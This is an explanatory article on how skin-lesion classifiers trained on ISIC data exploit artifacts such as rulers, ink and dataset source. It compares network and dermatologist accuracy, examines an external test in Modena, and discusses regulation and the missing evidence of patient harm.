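The test set included scars, inflammation and other conditions for which the networks had no training images. The teams knew that such images would appear, and the networks were supposed to put them in a ninth category. The top 25 entries put only 11% of them there and classified 47% as malignant, mostly as basal cell carcinoma. Combalia and colleagues suspected that the pink colour of many of these lesions was responsible. Pink is a real feature of basal cell carcinoma, so this error need not involve an artifact. Such errors could still cause many more false alarms at a new clinic than a benchmark suggests.

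Eighteen dermatologists also classified images from the test set. They practised on 90 training images, then worked in batches of 30.

| Diagnosis | Dermatologists | All entries | Top three entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Nevus | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Not in the training data | 26% | 6% | 1% |

On average, the dermatologists classified 15.7 of 30 images correctly, compared with 19.0 for the best entry. The comparison favours the networks, since most of the test images came from hospitals that had also supplied training images. Any trace of the source that helped predict the diagnosis would raise the networks' scores, but dermatologists would be unlikely to know, for example, that images from one camera almost always show nevi. The dermatologists also saw only single images, whereas in a clinic they could examine and question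 the patient.

The top three entries did better than the dermatologists on diagnoses included in the training data and far worse on those that were not. They failed almost completely on the untrained diagnoses, but the overall score partly hid this because it counted them as only one category of nine.

### ISIC-trained networks in Modena

Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ISIC-trained networks on 25,849 private images from the University Hospital of Modena in Italy. They combined ISIC's 2019 and 2020 datasets, removed duplicates, and kept part of the combined set for an internal test, training on the rest. The results below are for one network, EfficientNet-B3, used to separate melanomas from everything else.

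| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, internal test | 0.967 | 72% | 98% |
| Modena | 0.798 | 50% | 91% |

The AUC fell by 17 points on the Modena images. Having fewer rulers is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because a ruler alone gives an AUC of at most about 0.57 in ISIC 2019. Bolelli and colleagues describe rulers, ink and patches as almost absent in Modena, but 7% of the images there have rulers and 1.9% have ink, compared with 14% and 2.5% in Wegley and colleagues' count for ISIC 2019.

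Combining the two ISIC datasets created a much stronger cue. Melanomas make up 17.8% of the 2019 images and only 1.8% of the 2020 images. About 88% of all the melanomas therefore come from the 2019 dataset, compared with 39% of the other lesions. A classifier that recognised only the dataset would have an AUC of

0.5 + (0.88 − 0.39)/2 ≈ 0.75

on the internal test. In Modena, that cue would be useless. The calculation doesn't show that the network used it, but differences in cameras and image processing could make the datasets easy to tell apart. Reporting the AUC separately for the 2019 and 2020 images would be a simple way to check.

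Bolelli and colleagues conclude instead that their experiments do not support earlier claims of strong bias in ISIC data. They altered the images to weaken one clinical sign at a time and trained new networks on each version. Making the lesions more symmetrical lowered EfficientNet-B3's internal AUC from 0.967 to 0.945, and removing colour lowered it to 0.956. These drops are good evidence that networks can learn from the signs dermatologists use, but they don't rule out shortcuts, because a network can use both those signs and the artifacts.

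Another of their experiments supports their position better. They cropped or padded the images so that every lesion filled 80% of the picture, which usually removed much of the surrounding skin. EfficientNet-B3's AUC rose slightly, to 0.972, and the other network's fell by 0.002. Objects at the edges therefore seem to have added little to the score, although enlarging the lesion could have hidden a small loss. Cropping would not remove a difference in colour or sharpness between the two datasets.

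### How an external test can mislead

A fall like the one in Modena can have many causes besides lost shortcuts, including a change in the type of photograph. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* reports an AUC of 0.866 on dermoscopic images and 0.780 on ordinary close-ups. Sensitivity fell from 88% to 61%, while specificity rose from 69% to 79%. Close-ups lack some of the structures visible through a skin microscope, so a network can do worse on them without losing any shortcut.

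The opposite error occurs when the new clinic has the same habits. In the invented results below, the same network has learned to associate rulers with melanoma.

| Clinic | AUC, images as taken | AUC, rulers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| New clinic that also measures worrying moles | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| New clinic that never uses rulers | 0.82 | 0.82 |

A conventional external test gives only the first column. At the second clinic, the network seems to lose just two points and looks robust, although rulers still add five points to its score. At the third, it loses eight points, only four of them because the rulers are missing. The other four remain when we compare images without rulers from the first and third clinics.

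The second column is therefore essential, and researchers could obtain it by photographing each mole with and without a ruler at every clinic. The Heidelberg team used this approach for ink. It requires an extra photograph of each mole but avoids the problems of editing images with software. For artifacts that doctors can't remove, such as pacemakers or chest drains, researchers would have to rely on stratified results or careful edits.

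Results at a new clinic also depend on its mix of diseases. A different share of melanomas changes ordinary accuracy but does not by itself change the AUC. If the clinic sees different benign lesions, specificity and AUC can change even when the share of melanomas is the same.

### Regulation and reporting

The US Food and Drug Administration addresses confounded test data most directly in radiology. Its rules for several kinds of software that detect or flag findings in images require test sets with enough cases from important subgroups, including those defined by relevant confounders and by how the images were acquired. A chest drain would fit that description well, but the rules don't specify which confounders are relevant, so test sets are only sure to account for drains if someone thinks to include them.

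The European Union's AI Act is more general. Once its requirements for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect health and safety. The data will also have to reflect the setting where the system will be used. Counting artifacts by diagnosis would be an obvious part of this examination, but the Act does not require it.

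Under the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), researchers publishing a study should explain how they divided their data, report testing on external data, and analyze the cases their model got wrong. Through that kind of error analysis, a radiologist noticed that a network was missing pneumothoraces without drains. Still, a paper could satisfy all these items without counting the rulers in each class or testing what happens when they are removed.

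Combalia and colleagues recommend analysing performance by image source, body site, image attributes and clinical features. This would have revealed the MoleMax result, which the overall score hid. Requiring a paired test for every artifact that doctors commonly leave in the image would be even more useful. The Heidelberg experiments found a severe problem using only 130 lesions, so these tests would take modest effort compared with collecting more than 100,000 training images.

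### Evidence of harm to patients

Researchers do not appear to have published any case of patient harm traced to a shortcut artifact. The Heidelberg experiments measured the network's scores, not what happened to patients afterwards. Their results suggest that unnecessary biopsies are the most likely harm from ink and scale bars, because both mainly caused false alarms. A coloured patch or a missing chest drain could lead a network to miss disease, which is a more dangerous error.

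The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. FotoFinder requires users to report safety incidents to the company and the national authority, but a doctor first has to recognise that an artifact caused the error. An unnecessary biopsy may look like ordinary caution, and a missed melanoma may come to light only months later. Investigators would then need the original image, the score and a record of whether the score had changed the doctor's decision. FotoFinder's server deletes each image as soon as it calculates the score, which protects privacy but leaves the clinic with the only copy.
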